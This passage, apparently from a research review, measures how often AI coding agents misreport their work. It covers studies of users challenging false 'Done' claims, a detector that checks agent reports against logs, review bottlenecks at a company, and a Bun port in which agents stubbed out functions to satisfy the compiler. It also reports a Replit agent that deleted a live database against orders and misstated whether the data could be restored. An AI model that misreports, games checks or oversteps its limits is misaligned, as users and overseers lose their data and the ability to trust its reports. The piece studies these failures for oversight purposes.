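Among the overstatements, a few of which belong to more than one category, 110 presented incomplete or incorrect work as complete, and 71 promised that the software would handle a situation it didn't. In 56, the agent treated a real but partial result as proof of something larger. One agent, for example, tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it belonged to and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung.

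In another case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request that a contributor had made from a fork, the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the fork, which the pull request tracked. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent first tried a different branch name, which changed nothing. It then realized it had used the wrong copy, uploaded the work to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

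The tests had passed and the upload had happened, so someone had to compare its destination with the request to find the error.

Sorting out a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (the averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes). These times understate the burden because they leave out the gaps before each user message, when the user would have been reading or testing the work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably with the broken software rather than the false claim.

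### Why a share of known bad cases is not a failure rate

The 69.3% figure applies only to errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. It doesn't mean that agents overstate their success in 69.3% of all reports, or even of false reports.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 60 overstate its success and 40 give the wrong cause of a problem. The user notices half of the overstatements, because something visibly doesn't work, but only a tenth of the wrong causes. The user then complains about 30 overstatements and 4 wrong causes. Overstatements make up 88% of the complaints, but 60% of the false reports and 6% of all reports. The same 34 complaints could have come from 10,000 reports, so no one could work out from the complaints alone how often the agent's reports are false.

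To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. Of these 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one. The researchers don't present this as a rate for all of SWE-chat, because long sessions counted the same as short ones and some reports lacked the records needed to check every claim. An agent can also finish a task and misstate how it did so, so the figure doesn't measure how often tasks failed.

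Comparing this sample with the complaints suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 episodes of misreporting in 20,574 sessions, so at most about 18% of sessions were affected. Part of the difference comes from Yang and colleagues' stricter standard, which can count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had too little evidence for it. Their sessions also came from a different mix of tools.

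Missing sessions can also distort a rate. A model judge gave SWE-chat sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. But a session may not enter the collection if the developer gives up and never saves any work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if one in five of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero.

Another approach is to test agents on a sample of everything users ask for. In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 76,155 sessions in which real users had an agent use tools through the OpenClaw harness. They rebuilt 281 requests as tasks with the necessary files and a program to check the result. The best of 14 models solved 65.8%. This is closer to a completion rate for real work than any count of complaints, but the researchers had to drop requests whose purpose they couldn't recover, whose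 files they couldn't rebuild, or whose results required a judgment of taste. They also rewrote the remaining requests to make sense on their own. The mix of task types stayed close to that of the original sessions, but this doesn't show that the discarded requests were as hard as the ones they kept.

### Checking reports against the log

Yang and colleagues also used their sample to test whether software could find unfaithful claims before a user relies on them. Their detector, FaithDetector, is GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. It reads a report and the agent's log up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

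| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| Flagged claims that were really unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The detailed instructions cut the false acceptance rate by about two thirds. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code required the user to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy and the simpler method didn't. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, even though it had not existed before and the installation had succeeded.

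These results are much better than those of the judges in Advani's study, but those judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, while FaithDetector only compares individual statements with a log. An agent that honestly reports a failed task would correctly pass this check. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and they have not tested it in private company projects.

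### Twice as many changes at one company

Developers also judge an agent's work when they decide whether to keep it. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project. Developers discarded most of the rest. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, the figure was 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean the code was better or that developers examined it less carefully.

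In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company did not limit the use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

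The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But AI may not account for the whole increase in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate was a 46% increase, but other methods gave different results, and developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

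The extra work soon exceeded what reviewers could handle. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic AI review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. If all these figures cover the same period, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

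The usual signs of poor quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

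A merge shows that the new code could be combined with the existing project and that a person or an automatic rule accepted it. In many projects, it also means that the tests passed, but it doesn't show that anyone compared the change with the original request. The merge rate can stay the same while quality falls, if reviewers become more lenient. Similarly, a finance manager who approves every reconciliation without opening it has an approval rate of 100%, however good or bad the agent's work is. A low revert rate is also limited evidence, because a faulty change is reverted only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix. Careful review matters, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

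Evidence from public projects is mixed on how often people review work done with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

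### From code to software that people use

Some accepted code never reaches a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone raised the number of commits by 180%, projects per developer by 50%, and published releases by 30%.

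The difference between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases is somewhat exaggerated. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't publish software directly. Without them, commits increased by 140%, which is a fairer comparison. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a developer who completes twice as many tasks may publish larger releases rather than more of them.

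Demirer and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it, X, with new human effort, H. The data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. If the two count equally, a stage produces

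$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling X while H stays at 1 raises Y to 1.21, and no increase in X alone can raise Y above 1.26. Similarly, an agent that drafts ten times as many reconciliations helps the finance manager very little if she still has to check each one herself.

The researchers then looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data can't separate these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use. An agent can complete a task without adding to any of these counts, so the small rise in releases is not evidence that agents failed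 at the tasks developers gave them.

### A port with a reference and research without one

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one large delegated job, in which agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite the original 535,496 lines of code. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he got the new version to pass Bun's tests in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own model.

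The agents had a lot of supervision. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when he saw problems.

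One problem closely resembled the shortcuts that models learn from faulty graders. When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

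Sumner could tell how much work remained because the old program showed what every part of the new one should do. Bun also had tests containing a million checks, which could run on both versions because they didn't depend on the language the program was written in. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and by 14 May the new version had passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

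Sumner reports that Claude Code switched to the new version of Bun in June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Such wide use with so little notice makes a serious fault in common operations unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about features of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use.

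Open-ended research rarely has an existing result to compare against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A test can show that an experiment runs, but a researcher has to judge whether it answers the question. Three projects are too few to support a general rule, and they used different models with different levels of human supervision. Still, the outcomes fit the idea that the availability of a good checker matters as much as the size of the job.

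### Incidents and complaints that users publish

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

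A single case like this shows that an agent can ignore an explicit instruction and then give false information about the damage, but not how often this happens. Withholding access to a live database would prevent an agent from deleting it, even if the agent ignored instructions.

In session records, Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions. In these episodes, agents did things like publish a release without confirmation or delete unsaved work. The count is uncertain because a model rated the severity of the damage, and its ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of the cases they checked. Developers may also be less willing to make their worst sessions public.

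Collections of user-reported incidents contain more serious failures, but they leave out the tasks that agents complete successfully. People are also far more likely to report an obvious failure, such as a deleted database, than one they may not notice, such as a supplier's double billing. A widely used product may attract more reports than a less popular one that fails more often, and a rise in reports over time may only reflect wider use. These collections are still valuable for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. According to Yang and colleagues, Hasan and Biswas examined incidents reported on GitHub together with published research, and found agents that claimed actions without support, fabricated evidence and gave false assurances. They recommend linking an agent's status reports to its commands, its changes and the state of the system.

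Users also write about the effort of checking. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on practitioners' published views, including an article titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" He et al. cite developers who describe reviewing as "an endless stream of AI slop". People with strong opinions are the most likely to publish them, and some have something to sell, such as a company in the collection that claims its review tool outperforms Claude.

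At the company that He and colleagues studied, the complaint was largely accurate. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. That figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long a person worked on each pull request. To tell whether delegating her invoices saves time, the finance manager would need to know how long a person still spends working on them and how long she takes to reconcile them herself.
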